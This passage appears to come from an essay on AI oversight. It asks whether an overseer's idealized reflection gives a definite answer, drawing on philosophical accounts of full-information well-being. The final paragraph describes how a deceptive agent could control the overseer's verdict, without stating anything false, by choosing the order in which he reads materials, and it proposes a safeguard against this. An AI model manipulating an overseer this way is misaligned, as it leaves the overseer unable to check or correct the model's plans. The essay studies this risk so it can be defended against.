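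### Whether reflection gives a definite answer

Even a perfect stand-in for Hugh would need to know how long Hugh should reflect and under what conditions. Christiano worried that very long reflection could change the thinker. Someone might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that they were living in a simulation. He preferred to predict what he would say after a few hours at his desk under completely normal conditions, and to move gradually to more powerful overseers. A judgment reached in a few hours is also easier to predict, but that may be too little time to learn all the relevant facts about a complicated plan.

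Philosophers have long discussed a similar question about what is good for a person. Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, defines a value as something "we would be disposed, under ideal conditions, to value", then asks what conditions are ideal and who "we" are. Peter Railton's answer, quoted in Metapsychology's review of his essays, *Facts, Values, and Norms*, is to imagine giving a person, A, complete information and unlimited powers of thought and imagination. What is good for A depends on what this idealized version, A+, would want A to want.

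The last step is to ask what a fully informed user would want their actual, less informed self to want. A tourist who knew every street would have no use for a map, but would want their lost self to want one. An assistant that skipped this step and simply copied the informed user's wishes would never offer directions.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that what the informed self can reasonably want for the ordinary one is limited by what it could reliably convey. This limit matters for oversight too, because if Arthur predicts that a better-informed Hugh would approve of a plan for reasons that nobody could explain to the real Hugh, Hugh cannot check the prediction.

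Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the full information approach "unworkable". He argues that to compare two lives properly, a person may have to know what each is like from the inside. If the person lives one after the other, memories of the first will change their experience of the second. Someone who has been rich can't find out what it is like to be a monk who has never known wealth. If the person forgets each life before starting the next, they may judge the lives differently at different times, and then they need a way to decide which judgment counts. A critic can reply that people often compare lives roughly, without perfect knowledge. Rough comparisons are enough for many choices, but a critic who relies on them gives up the claim that full information settles every question about a person's good.

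Joe Carlsmith, who later co-wrote Claude's constitution, raises wider difficulties. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, for reasons the ordinary Joe can't grasp, and says that a world of happy puppies would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith sees no obvious way to tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or has simply come to have alien values.

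Another of his examples is a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who is deciding how to reflect has to decide whether to read it. Afterwards they will consider it enlightening, but that doesn't show it was, since successful brainwashing would leave them equally satisfied. If we let people choose their own method of reflection, they may choose badly. We could instead ask what method they would choose after ideal reflection, but then we need to know what ideal reflection is, so the definition is circular.

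The philosopher David Enoch explains why these puzzles don't affect every judgment. We want a watch to have a full battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, and if it did, we would have no reason to prefer a working watch. Whether a diamond is in a vault doesn't depend on Hugh's opinion, so we know which conditions help him judge that. Whether he should value wealth or solitude may depend partly on him. If it does, we have no independent fact to test his reflection against.

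Carlsmith accepts some indeterminacy. He expects the different people he might become to disagree about a lot, but he doubts that any plausible one would want to spend his life eating bricks. Most of the deceptions in earlier sections are equally easy to judge. Almost any way of informing Hugh would lead him to reject a glass copy of his diamond, a failed installation or a 4K television sold as 8K.

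A deceptive agent could exploit the harder cases without stating anything false. Suppose Hugh would approve of a plan if he read the egoist novel first, but reject it if he read it last. An agent that chose the reading order could then determine his verdict. A developer could guard against this by predicting Hugh's verdict under several orders and letting the agent act only when the predictions agree. When they disagree, Hugh has to decide himself, and on Carlsmith's view he may partly create his values by doing so.
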